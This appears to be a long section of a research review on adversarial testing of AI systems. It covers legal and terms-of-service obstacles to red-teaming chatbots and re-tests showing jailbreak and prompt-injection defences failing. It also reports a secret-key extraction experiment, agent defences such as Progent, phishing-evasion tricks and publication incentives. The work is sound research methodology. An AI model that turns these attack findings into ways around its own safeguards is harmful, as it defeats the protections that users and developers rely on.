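Testing a commercial chatbot by trying to make it misbehave usually breaks its terms of service. Longpre and colleagues examined the policies of seven companies in early 2024. They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing pictures. Enforcement was uneven, and often lax at OpenAI.

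Losing an account can stop a researcher's other projects too. Longpre et al. report that some of their colleagues delayed work until others had gone first, or chose milder tests than the risks called for. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who do this research, so it can't show how many others never started. HPC and Joint Academic Researchers (2024), in a letter to the US Copyright Office, cite an open letter in which more than 350 AI researchers and professionals expressed similar fears. The signatures show that the worry is common, but they don't measure how many tests it has prevented.

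The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. Musser and colleagues think it is unclear whether the law covers many attacks on AI, because someone who types a prompt into a public chatbot hasn't broken into anything. The law also prohibits damaging a computer, and defines damage broadly as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system. The workshop's participants generally advised against amending the law because they feared that a ban on "AI hacking" would cover too much. They preferred to leave the question to the courts.

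In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under this law. Research qualifies if the researcher tests a computer solely to find or fix a security flaw, takes care to avoid harm, and uses the results mainly to make such systems or their users safer. Under the same policy, breaking a website's terms of service is not enough for a criminal charge.

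This protection has gaps. EFF's *DOJ's New CFAA Policy Is a Good Start* (2022) points out that companies can still bring civil suits and that states have their own anti-hacking laws. The policy is also written for security research, and a study of whether a chatbot gives racist answers under pressure may not qualify. HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward outsiders for reporting flaws, had asked the Justice Department how the policy applies to AI, but as of January 2026 the department had not issued further guidance, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

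Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act raises a separate problem because it prohibits people from getting around technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Researchers asked for an exemption to test AI trustworthiness, but the Librarian of Congress refused it in October 2024. One reason, according to HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, was too little evidence that the section had deterred testing. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that the head of the Copyright Office also attributed the researchers' difficulties to the companies' control of their platforms.

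The refusal came with a useful clarification. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that, in the office's view, jailbreak prompts and several other common methods do not by themselves violate the section. The centre's allies had campaigned for that clarification, so its account is not neutral, but the centre concedes that researchers still have no formal safe harbour. Researchers had another chance in 2026, when the U.S. Copyright Office invited petitions by August 24 for exemptions that would run from October 2027 to October 2030. The office issued its proposed rules on October 28.

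If the Copyright Office is right about the cause, companies can help researchers more than a change in copyright law would. Longpre and colleagues ask companies not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting flaws, and not to suspend their accounts. Universities or other independent bodies could decide who gets access, and suspended researchers could appeal. After seeing a draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its existing legal protection to academic research on model safety, though the exact scope of the protection remained unclear.

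On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a standard promise of this kind for its customers. A company that adopts it agrees not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to grant researchers limited exemptions from its terms of service, and to support them if somebody else makes a claim against them. Adoption is voluntary, and the promise covers only systems the company owns or controls.

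The largest developers also set their own conditions for outside testing. OpenAI selects the members of its network of outside testers, some of whom may work as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop. Under its disclosure policy, Anthropic asks researchers to do only the minimum necessary to prove that a flaw exists, and to coordinate with the company before publishing it. That limit makes sense for ordinary software, where one demonstration is enough, but researchers estimating an attack success rate have to try hundreds of prompts and record every harmful reply.

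Lawmakers have recently paid more attention to official auditors. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reports that in September California enacted the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products. A bill in the House of Representatives would require security audits of the most powerful models by auditors accredited by the Department of Commerce. Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that provides for registered outside evaluators. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early, private draft. These measures could produce more adversarial tests of a few leading models, but they would probably do little for a doctoral student who wants to test a chatbot and publish the result.

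Some tests are legally risky whatever the company promises. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) explains that testing whether a model can generate this material may produce illegal images, and that US federal law has no exception for testers. Arkansas and some other states have one, but it doesn't protect testers from federal prosecution.

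### Ethics review

Ethics review has been less of an obstacle than the law, mainly because much adversarial research never goes through it. University review boards oversee studies of people, but most attacks on machine learning use public datasets. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2020) examined seven papers on hats, clothes and glasses that hide the wearer from cameras or face recognition. All seven involved tests on people, but none discussed consent procedures or formal approval. Two tested on only one person, and the largest reported sample was ten. Albert and colleagues paid particular attention to papers with wide press coverage, so the seven may not be typical.

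Ethics review could become more relevant with language models, because people recruited to attack a chatbot, or to read and label its worst replies, are exposed to disturbing material. Getting approval and supporting participants properly take time, which is another reason to use an LLM judge despite its errors. Narrow tests would also help, and Schwinn and colleagues mention less contact with harmful material as one benefit of such tests.

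Researchers also have to decide what to publish. Longpre and colleagues found no agreement on whether to warn a company first, or whether to publish the prompts that worked. To be safe, some researchers share their findings only with close contacts, so other groups cannot repeat the test.

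## What re-tests and audits of published evaluations found

Reviewers often see only the author's own attack, so most of what is known about the quality of published tests comes from outsiders. Some attacked published defences again, while others read papers and recorded their mistakes. The defences usually did far worse in the re-tests than in the original papers. However, the re-tests cover only a small part of the literature, and few used randomly chosen defences.

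### Re-tests of image defences

The best-known early re-test appeared in February 2018. Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences accepted for that year's ICLR, all presented as able to withstand white-box attacks but without a mathematical proof. They defeated seven, all of which relied on gradient masking. The preprint came out before ICLR met, and ICML published the paper three months after ICLR, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023).

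The team included a whole class of papers from one conference, so it can't be accused of picking easy targets. But nine defences is a small sample, so even {"if"} treated as a random one, it leaves a wide range: such attacks could break anywhere from 40% to 97% of similar defences.

In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues defeated all thirteen defences they examined, which had appeared at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. This result was in one way more discouraging than the first, because the developers had generally followed the standard advice to try adaptive attacks of their own, but their tests were still too weak.

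Croce and Hein tested more models in the same year, running AutoAttack on over 50 from recent papers. In all but one case they measured lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. A small drop doesn't reflect badly on a paper, since a different attack will often find a few more failures. A drop of ten points is more serious because it can easily change which of two defences looks better. An attack redesigned for a particular defence might have lowered some of the figures further.

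*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that later work showed over thirty peer-reviewed image defences to be ineffective. The five studies it cites for this do not include the 2018 study, so the figure is probably low. Schwinn and colleagues' count of more than 50 isn't limited to images. Neither number is exact, partly because people disagree about what counts as a break. For example, Carlini's group counts eight defences broken by the 2018 study, but the study itself reports seven.

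### A re-test of language-model defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) re-tested 12 defences meant to protect language models against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

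The developers had usually tested their defences on fixed lists of old prompts, or with general attack programs that were not adapted to the defence and were run with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than image research practice ten years earlier. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, so a faulty LLM judge is unlikely to have produced the high success rates.

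These rates don't show which of the 12 defences is best, because the team followed each paper's own test procedure and the procedures differ. The rates also don't show how long an ordinary attacker would need, because the team deliberately gave the attacker plenty of computing power. It reasoned that a defence isn't secure if someone can beat it with a day's work on a cluster of graphics processors. That is the normal standard in computer security, but a company that wants to deter casual misuse might accept a lower one.

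### An audit of 30 security papers

Auditors read papers instead of attacking systems, so they can cover work that nobody has time to rebuild. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) looked for ten common pitfalls in 30 papers published at the four leading security conferences over the previous decade. The papers use machine learning for tasks such as detecting malware, network intrusions and flaws in code.

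Two reviewers read each paper independently, then discussed it with a third present who could settle disputes. When in doubt, they chose the verdict that was kinder to the authors. They refined their definitions twice, and each time went back over the papers they had already finished. Before they settled disputes, their agreement was 0.83 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that corrects for chance. Researchers normally treat anything above 0.8 as reliable. The team picked papers that they considered representative, so the percentages don't generalize to security research as a whole.

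Every paper had at least three of the pitfalls. The most common was unrepresentative data, which affected 90% of the papers at least partly, and in 73% the model had learned from information that it would not have in practice. Both are faults in ordinary evaluation. The pitfall that directly concerns adversarial testing is an "inappropriate threat model", which means failing to properly consider attacks on the learning system itself. It was at least partly present in more than half of the papers.

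This is the closest thing to a prevalence figure for fields with an obvious opponent, but it doesn't give the share of papers without an adversarial test. Reviewers did not count a pitfall if the authors had narrowed their claims to allow for it, so a paper could avoid being counted without reporting any attack. The pitfall also may not apply to a few of the papers, in which the attacker uses the learning system, for example to work out which websites someone visits through an encrypted connection.

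Some of the other pitfalls also leave openings for an attacker. Arp and colleagues trained an Android malware detector on harmless apps from Google's store and malicious ones mostly from Chinese stores, a mixture that can easily arise in common datasets. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address of Google's store, so the detector had partly learned where apps came from. When both kinds of apps came from Google's store, the share of malware the detector caught fell from 96% to 85%. Nobody had attacked the detector, but a malware author who discovered this weakness could presumably exploit it.

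Arp and colleagues also asked 135 of the papers' authors for their views. The 49 who replied had written 13 of the 30 papers. On average they admitted to 2.8 pitfalls in their own work, and they agreed with the audit's specific findings 63% of the time. People who disliked the findings may have been less willing to answer, so agreement among all 135 could be lower.

### An audit of 72 papers on language models

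*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, December 2025) is a similar audit with a better sample. It covers papers about security that depended on language models and appeared at eight leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. A keyword search found more than 1,000 candidates, and the audit includes all 72 that fitted these criteria. A little over half of the 72 study the security of language models themselves, and the others use language models for tasks such as finding flaws in code.

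Fifteen researchers shared the reading, with two independently judging each paper. The pairs then discussed their differences, and a larger group settled the 25 of 648 verdicts on which they couldn't agree. The average kappa for the initial verdicts was 0.55, which is only moderate agreement and well below the figure in the earlier audit, so the exact percentages depend somewhat on who read which paper.

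Every audited paper had at least one of the nine pitfalls. None of the pitfalls is about threat models or adaptive attacks, so the audit can't show how many authors attacked their own systems properly. But four of them can distort the results of an attack. The table counts papers in which a pitfall was fully, partly or probably present.

| Pitfall | Papers affected, of 72 | Affected papers that discuss it |
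|---|---|---|
| The exact version of the model is unclear | 62 | 0 |
| Claims go beyond the models tested | 34 | 5 |
| One fixed or vague prompt for every model | 23 | 5 |
| Nobody checked labels from a language model | 15 | 9 |

The last row includes LLM judges that score jailbreaks. The row on fixed prompts matters for attacks because a badly formatted prompt can make a model look safer than it is.

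Evertz and colleagues showed that attack results can depend on the exact version of a model. They gave several models a secret key with instructions not to reveal it, then tried to extract it 1,000 times with a fixed set of attacks. The attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time on one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% on the next. Compression, which lets large models run on smaller computers, also mattered. On one release of a small open model, the attacks extracted the key in 19% of attempts at full precision and 58% when the model was compressed to four bits per parameter, while another release of the same model showed hardly any difference at four bits. A paper that names only "GPT-3.5 Turbo" or the open model therefore omits details that can triple the attack success rate.

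The 72 papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls that the auditors found or thought likely. The auditors conclude that most pitfalls go unrecognised, as Arp's team did when it found a discussion in 22% of cases. The later figure is lower almost entirely because it includes unclear model versions. Without them, it would be about 21%. No paper discussed that problem, which is unsurprising because anyone who noticed it would have added the version number.

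### Defences that held

Claims of moderate robustness have held up better under re-testing than claims of near-perfect robustness. Mądry and colleagues' method of training a classifier on attacked pictures was one of the two defences that Athalye and colleagues could not defeat. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was a modest 46%, but later attacks lowered it only slightly. Most of the best models on the RobustBench leaderboard use some version of the method.

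For AI agents, the most promising results come from protections outside the model. A separate program checks every action against a set of rules before the agent can carry it out. If the user asked for a summary of some emails, the program can block the agent from sending money, whatever the emails contain. An attacker who fools the model is still limited to actions that the rules allow.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues independently tested one such system, Progent, in a June 2026 preprint, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. They ran an agent on simulated tasks in three applications and attacked it with prompt injection. They repeated the whole experiment three times and averaged the results.

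| Application | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (messaging) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack succeeded less often than the standard one. An attacker who knows the defence is still at least as dangerous as one who doesn't, because he can always use the standard attack. Counting only the more successful attack for each application gives an average success rate of 4.8%, which is a fairer figure for the defence. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that their low number may partly reflect a weak attack. They wrote only one adaptive attack, by hand, and did not try to optimise it.

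The test was also limited to a small open model and eight user tasks per application. The attack never worked on the office tasks even without the defence, so those tasks could not show whether the defence helped. The defence also cut the share of tasks that the agent completed under attack from 45% to 27%, and an agent that does less gives an attacker fewer opportunities. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and the team's company builds security tools on the same principle.

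Still, the Progent paper had reported similar rates, from about 0.5% to 4.2%, for its own adaptive attacks on a stronger model. Together, the two results are modest evidence that checks outside the model are harder to get around than filters that try to recognise hostile text, but nobody has yet attacked these systems as hard as Nasr's team attacked the other 12 defences.

### Which defences get re-tested

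People who re-test defences probably prefer ones they expect to break. Suppose 100 of 200 published defences are weak, and a re-tester's shortlist contains 80 of the weak ones and 20 of the sound ones. Attacks then break 80% of the shortlist, although only half of the published defences are weak. If the re-tester publishes only the successful attacks, readers see the 80 broken defences and none of the 20 that withstood attack.

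A publishing convention described by Carlini and colleagues also skews which defences are re-tested. Researchers seldom consider breaking a single defence worth publishing, so they look for new kinds of failure that affect many defences. As a result, re-tests tend to cover defences that share a flaw. Re-testers also have little reason to examine the dozens of small variations on Mądry's training method, because an attack on one would probably work on the rest. They therefore leave out many examples of the type of defence that has held up best.

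Practical obstacles also affect which defences get re-tested. To build their benchmark, Carlini and colleagues searched over 600,000 preprints and found 1,652 that seemed to cover defences against adversarial examples. They narrowed these by hand to 211 sufficiently different defences with public code. They could get the code for only 46 papers to run within a few hours, mostly because the software was out of date or the instructions were incomplete. Authors who keep their code working may also test more carefully, in which case re-tests would make the field look better than it is.

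Some re-tests chose their targets in ways that were fair to the defences. Nasr and colleagues chose well-known defences that covered a wide range of techniques, and a defence usually becomes well known because people think it works. The 2018 study took all the defences of one type from a single conference.

The re-tests show that leading conferences have repeatedly accepted defences whose tests were far too weak, including some whose authors had tried to test them properly. They can't show what share of published defences would fail, because even 50 broken defences would be only 3% of the 1,652 papers, or 6% if half of those papers were about something else.

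### What real attackers do

A defence that fails against experts with unlimited computing power may still stop the people who actually attack it. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that researchers have concentrated on sophisticated attacks while criminals get by with simple ones. Several of the authors work in industry and had access to data that university researchers rarely see.

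Part of the evidence comes from a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector was unsure about 9,174 pages and passed them to human analysts. Two researchers went through about half of these pages until they had 100 that looked like deliberate attempts to confuse the detector. The company's name appeared in a different style in 25 of the 100, the logo was blurred in 23, and the name was missing in 16, all crude tricks that require no knowledge of the model.

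Apruzzese and colleagues admit they can't be certain how the attackers made these pages. A larger problem is that they looked only at pages the detector had classified with low confidence. If a sophisticated attack had caused the detector to classify a page as harmless with high confidence, the analysts would never have seen it. The sample shows that simple tricks are common, but it could easily have missed the most successful attacks.

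A review of all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, that appeared at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021 supports the complaint that researchers neglect the attacks that happen in practice. Of these papers, 63% used images in their experiments, while only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. Only 20% tested a real system. On a platform such as Facebook, a spammer also has to get past checks for automated behaviour and fake accounts, and often can't tell which check blocked the spam.

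Practitioners report few attacks on machine learning systems. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners, and 24 (17%) said someone had got around one of their AI systems. When asked for details, only five described an attack on the learning system itself, and two of those five doubted it was intentional. The others reported ordinary security problems, such as stolen data, or gave too little detail to classify.

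Grosse and colleagues recruited the 139 respondents through their own contacts and online communities, including one for an adversarial robustness toolkit, so the sample isn't random. Practitioners also can't report attacks they never noticed. The survey is best read as evidence about practitioners' priorities. Half of the respondents thought an attack on their AI systems in the next year was unlikely. Those at security companies took attacks on a model's inputs more seriously than the other respondents did, which makes sense because they face determined opponents every day.

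All of this evidence predates the spread of chatbots. The gap between research and practice is smaller for chatbots. Few phishers could carry out the attacks in a typical paper on image classifiers, but anyone can type a prompt, and skilled people often do better than attack programs. A test in which people try to talk a chatbot into misbehaving is therefore realistic and fairly strong.

It makes sense to test a phishing detector against simple tricks first. If blurring a logo is enough to get a page through, the detector's accuracy under tiny pixel changes hardly matters to its users. Testing simple tricks takes little time, but it can show only that the detector withstands those tricks, and criminals will look for others once those stop working. An author who claims general robustness still needs to test against a strong adaptive attack. Apruzzese and colleagues accept this. They consider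 it appropriate for researchers to assume an attacker who knows everything, and object only to requiring companies to treat that attacker as their most urgent problem.

The limits on the attacker should also come from the task. A rule that allows only tiny changes is too strict for phishing, where the attacker can remove the logo, but it can be too loose for a model that reads loan applications. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, explain that an applicant can't change his date of birth, and that his total debt has to equal the sum of his separate debts. An attack that ignores these constraints may find failures that no applicant could cause.

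Realistic tests should also report how much effort an attack takes. Researchers often measure effort by the number of queries to the system, which leaves out people's time. Apruzzese and colleagues analysed a 2021 contest in which four teams got ten phishing pages past seven detectors. The winners used the fewest queries, 320, but they were two people who took 42 days. A lone competitor used 608 queries and finished in 12 days.

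The number of attempts can matter as much as the attacker's skill. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, on an adaptive test of prompt injection in coding tasks. The attack succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. The one-attempt rate may be adequate for an agent that reads a stranger's message once a month, but the hundred-attempt rate is more relevant to an agent on a public inbox.

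## How publication rewards shape which evaluations are done

Lack of skill, time and computing power explains part of the weak testing that the re-tests exposed. A strong test may also make a paper harder to publish. How much harder depends on whether the paper proposes an ordinary method, a defence or an attack.

### Three authors

Suppose a researcher has a new image classifier that is two points more accurate than its rivals on standard data. If her reviewers don't expect an adversarial test, leaving it out won't hurt the paper's chances. If she runs one and the classifier holds up as well as its rivals, she can add a row to a table. If it does worse, the reviewers have a reason to reject the paper. The test may also take weeks that she could spend on a second dataset. Running it is probably not in her interest unless she claims that the classifier is secure or reliable.

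An author who presents an attack can't leave out the adversarial evaluation, because it is the paper's main result. A stronger attack makes a better paper, and reviewers can check a successful attack more easily than a failed one. The author can still make the attack look more dangerous than it is by choosing an easy target, such as an outdated or undefended model.

The author of a defence takes the biggest risk, because a strong test can refute the paper's main claim. The following numbers are invented. With a weak test, which the defence passes easily, reviewers accept the paper with a probability of 0.30. A strong test breaks four defences in five. If the defence survives, the paper is more convincing and the probability of acceptance rises to 0.45. If the defence breaks, it falls to 0.05. An author who runs the strong test and reports the result, whatever it is, has an overall chance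 of

0.2 × 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.13

Using the weak test instead of the strong one more than doubles the chance of acceptance. A less honest author can raise the chance further by running the strong test in private and reporting it only if the defence survives. Reviewers would remove both advantages if they recognised weak tests and accepted only, say, 5% of the papers that rely on one.

| What the author does | Chance with lenient reviewers | Chance with strict reviewers |
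|---|---|---|
| Runs only a weak test | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Runs a strong test and always reports it | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Reports the strong test only if the defence survives | 0.33 | 0.13 |

If reviewers reject every paper whose test they recognise as weak and treat other papers as before, the strong test becomes the better option for researchers once reviewers recognise about 57% of weak tests.

Accepting more successful defences would not be enough. Even if reviewers accepted every defence that survived a strong test, the honest author's chance of acceptance would rise only to 0.24, still below 0.30. Accepting honest reports of failure would have a larger effect, because failures are more common. If reviewers accepted 30% of those reports, her chance would be 0.33.

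Strictness would mean that published defences are better tested, but also that there are fewer of them. A defence paper now has at most a 13% chance of publication, so a researcher who expects a 30% chance with an attack or a new classifier may stop working on defences.

The example leaves out honesty, pride and the fear that somebody will break the defence in public. That fear is probably weak, since re-tests are rare.

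### Do reviewers recognise a weak test?

No one seems to have measured how often reviewers recognise weak tests. Zimmermann and colleagues think that readers of a research paper have little chance of spotting a flawed evaluation unless they study the code. Reviewers with several papers to read and a deadline will rarely do that.

In at least one case, reviewers missed flaws that were visible in the paper itself. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) examined SABRE, a defence that cleans up an input before classifying it. IEEE S&P, one of the top computer security conferences, had accepted the SABRE paper for 2024. The SABRE paper reported about 93% accuracy against an attacker who could turn any picture plain grey, which is impossible. On a speech task, it reported 84% accuracy without an attack and 96% under one, although an attack should lower accuracy.

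To show how visible these errors were, Carlini gave GPT-4, a 2023 language model, a checklist for testing defences and a screenshot of the paper. He asked for one sign of a flawed evaluation, and the model found both errors. The model's task was easier than a reviewer's because he told it which part of the paper to look at. SABRE's robust accuracy fell to 0% after he corrected one line of its evaluation code.

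The SABRE paper claimed that SABRE was almost as robust against adaptive attacks as against weak ones, but the only attack run was AutoAttack, which nobody had redesigned for SABRE. A stricter rule about what papers must mention would not have caught this, because reviewers looking for the words "adaptive attack" would have found them.

Carlini chose SABRE because its evaluation looked wrong, so the case can't show how often reviewers miss such errors. He does mention that the same conference had accepted another defence with a flawed evaluation a year earlier.

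### What studies of reviewing have measured

Studies of conference reviewing have mostly measured other influences on acceptance. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2020) studied papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020 and found signs of strong bias between institutions, even after controlling for paper quality. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) looked at reviewers' disagreement, confidence and tone, and at writing style.

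*Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, is about research topics and covers 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026. The overall acceptance rate was 30.4%, so the invented example's 0.30 is realistic, but its other numbers have no such basis.

Xu and colleagues found that papers with the same average score had different chances of acceptance depending on their topic. At a score of about 5, ICLR accepted 53% of papers in the five most successful topics and 7% in the five least successful. The typical gap between two topics at that score was much smaller, about six percentage points in 2026.

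They also compared ten fast-growing topics, such as language models that judge other models, with ten established ones, such as graph neural networks.

| Acceptance rate at ICLR | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten emerging topics | 40.5% | 32.5% |
| All papers | 32.2% | 28.5% |
| Ten established topics | 27.5% | 24.6% |

The emerging topics' advantage over the average paper fell from about eight points to four within a year. If the advantage comes from the topic itself, an author who spends six months redesigning attacks may submit the paper after much of that advantage has disappeared. This is speculation, because the data are observational and new topics may attract better papers. Xu and colleagues also can't tell whether reviewers in different fields use the same scores to mean different things. Not every fashionable topic did well, as ICLR accepted only 26% of papers on language-model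 agents in 2026.

The same study cites a conference that changed this pattern. The organisers of ACL 2023 matched reviewers to the kind of contribution each paper made, and papers outside the mainstream were no longer at a disadvantage. Assigning defence papers to people who have broken defences would plausibly also change the outcome, though ACL did not try that.

None of this shows whether a strong adversarial test raises or lowers a paper's chances of publication. Answering that would require comparing defence papers that differ in the strength of their adversarial tests but are otherwise similar.

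### Records, novelty and citations

Many researchers believe that reviewers want a new idea and the best score yet. Musser and colleagues write that academics, companies and government researchers all have incentives to focus on "marginal improvements in summary performance metrics". That claim reflects the views of workshop participants, not a finding from data.

Competition for the best ordinary accuracy puts robust methods at a disadvantage. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that training on attacked pictures, the most reliable defence for image classifiers, usually makes a model less accurate on normal pictures. An author who trains a classifier this way will probably fall behind on an accuracy leaderboard, which does not measure the robustness gained.

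Hutchinson and colleagues sampled 200 conference papers and noticed very few whose only contribution was a new dataset for an existing task. They suspect that reviewers look for a new model, task or metric. If they are right, a careful attack on an existing system would have little appeal to reviewers, because it introduces none of these. But the sample included only published papers, so it can't show whether reviewers rejected many dataset papers or researchers wrote few.

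Citations are easier to measure than reviewers' preferences. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied 31 benchmarks for prompt injection, jailbreaks and hallucination (false statements that a language model presents as fact). They spent more than 220 hours trying to run the benchmarks' code, and only 39% of the repositories ran without changes. Benchmarks with prominent authors and code that worked immediately had more citations, but those with cleaner, more maintainable code did not.

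The correlations between working code and citations suggest that researchers choose tests partly for convenience. A fixed list of prompts that runs immediately will attract more users than instructions for designing an adaptive attack. The evidence is limited because the sample is only 31 benchmarks and the correlations don't prove that working code caused the citations. Chu and colleagues also measured the quality of the code, not the strength of the attacks, so a well-written benchmark may still be a weak test.

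### Negative results and refutations

A researcher who breaks her own defence has a negative result. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) suggests a question that would help reviewers treat her fairly: "Might I have accepted this paper if the authors had done a worse job?" Its example is a paper with one simple idea that improves performance and two that don't. It argues that reviewers should prefer this paper to one that combines all three ideas and gets the same improvement without checking which helped.

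The same defence might show 90% robust accuracy against a weak attack and 40% against a strong one. A reviewer who would accept a paper reporting the first result but reject one reporting the second is penalising the author for doing better work. Lipton and Steinhardt recommend that reviewers guard against this, but they do not provide data on how reviewers behave.

Early attacks on other people's defences taught researchers something new about why defences fail. By 2024, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), breaking a defence mostly meant applying known techniques rigorously until something worked. Such work is useful, but reviewers who want novelty will find little in it.

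Refutations can also take more work than is apparent from the finished paper. After Carlini's first attack on SABRE, its authors changed their code three times, and he broke each new version. This continued for about a month after he first published his results. Each break needed only a tiny change to the code, but each time he had to find out what the authors had changed, including parts their paper never described.

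A refuted idea can still prove useful. The 2024 evaluation points out that training on attacked pictures and a faster variant of it both came from researchers who returned to ideas that others had tried and wrongly dismissed. It also suggests that the defence it broke may be useful for other purposes, such as interpreting models. Failures are therefore worth publishing in detail, so that later researchers can see exactly what failed.

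Broken defences still appear in new papers as if they worked. The SABRE paper compared its results with those of ME-Net, a defence from December 2019 that other researchers had broken by February 2020. SABRE's authors told Carlini they knew about this, but the paper neither mentioned it nor tried a similar attack on its own defence. The paper also reported that a model trained on attacked pictures was only 30% accurate on images of handwritten digits, when the correct figure was above 90%. Both choices made SABRE look better by comparison.

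Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that many defences had been built on work that others had already shown to be broken, but they gave no count. Counting citations alone would not show how common this is, because a paper may cite a broken defence to warn readers about it.

### More attacks than defences

If defences are risky to publish, researchers may prefer to write about attacks. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that they do, and that this harms the field. He sorted the works cited in 16 "systematization of knowledge" papers, which are reviews that organise the research on a topic in computer security, into attacks, defences and others. After removing duplicates, he counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1.

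He also counted attacks and defences in further surveys. The 15 for which he gives a ratio averaged 2.15 attacks per defence. Averaging ratios exaggerates the imbalance, because surveys with ratios of 4 and 1/4 average 2.1 even though they are equally lopsided in opposite directions. Adding up the papers in all 15 surveys gives 627 attacks and 374 defences, or 1.68 to 1.

The ratio of attacks to defences varies by venue. In the 16 reviews, papers from security conferences and journals have a ratio of 2.10 (189 attacks and 90 defences), while those from AI venues have a ratio of 1.12 (332 and 297). All four leading security conferences have more attacks than defences, with ratios from 1.95 at ACM CCS to 3.50 at USENIX Security. The general AI conferences have slightly more defences, with ratios of 0.82 at NeurIPS, 0.84 at ICML and 0.95 at ICLR. The computer vision conferences have far more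 attacks. ECCV's ratio is 17, though this probably means that the reviews cite hardly any defences from that conference.

Zhang thinks attacks are easier to publish than defences for several reasons. A new attack needs to work only once, while a defence has to hold against every attack within its threat model, on many models and without making them much less useful. Authors can also apply a known attack to each new AI product and call the result new. A successful attack makes a good story, and people often see it as a discovery about how a system works, while they tend to see a defence as a temporary repair.

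Zhang adds two practical reasons. A university laboratory can demonstrate an attack cheaply, but a working defence may require new hardware or changes to a product. Companies have little reason to publish the defences they use, so some defences in use may be missing from the literature. He supports these explanations with examples from the reviews but did not measure any of them.

One of his examples is federated learning, in which several parties train a model together and share updates instead of their data. Some attacks try to reconstruct the private data from an update, and they often work best when the update comes from a single training example. Researchers who propose attacks can therefore run weak tests too, by choosing a setting in which almost any attack would succeed.

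Zhang's claim that defences face a stricter standard seems to conflict with the many weakly tested defences that passed review. Both can be true if reviewers are fairly lenient and the researchers who later try to break the defences are not. Zhang suggests that the ratio is nearly even at AI conferences because they may be more open to defences, but they may also be less demanding about how authors test them.

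The ratio of attack to defence papers among published work can't show what reviewers prefer, because nobody knows how many of each kind were submitted. If security conferences receive twice as many attack papers as defence papers, they will publish about twice as many even if reviewers are neutral.

The totals also depend heavily on which reviews Zhang included. Readers can recalculate the ratio without some of those reviews by using his figures for each one, though these figures still contain duplicates.

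| Reviews included | Attacks | Defences | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 787 | 563 | 1.40 |
| All except one on black-box attacks | 615 | 558 | 1.10 |
| All except one on certified robustness | 768 | 401 | 1.92 |

A review of black-box attacks naturally cites more attacks (172) than defences (5), while a review of mathematical guarantees for defended models cites 19 attacks and 162 defences. Leaving out either review changes the overall ratio a great deal. Zhang notes that the most lopsided reviews cover particular kinds of attack or defence, but he still reads the ratio as a sign of how the field works.

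Some labels are also debatable. Zhang counts tools that protect people from face recognition as attacks, because they make the recognition system fail. He labelled papers that contain both an attack and a defence by whichever seemed more important. He doesn't report how often two people would have chosen the same label.

Attacks began to outnumber defences around 2016, and the gap was widest in 2021. It then narrowed, but Zhang warns that this probably reflects the time it takes for new papers to appear in reviews.

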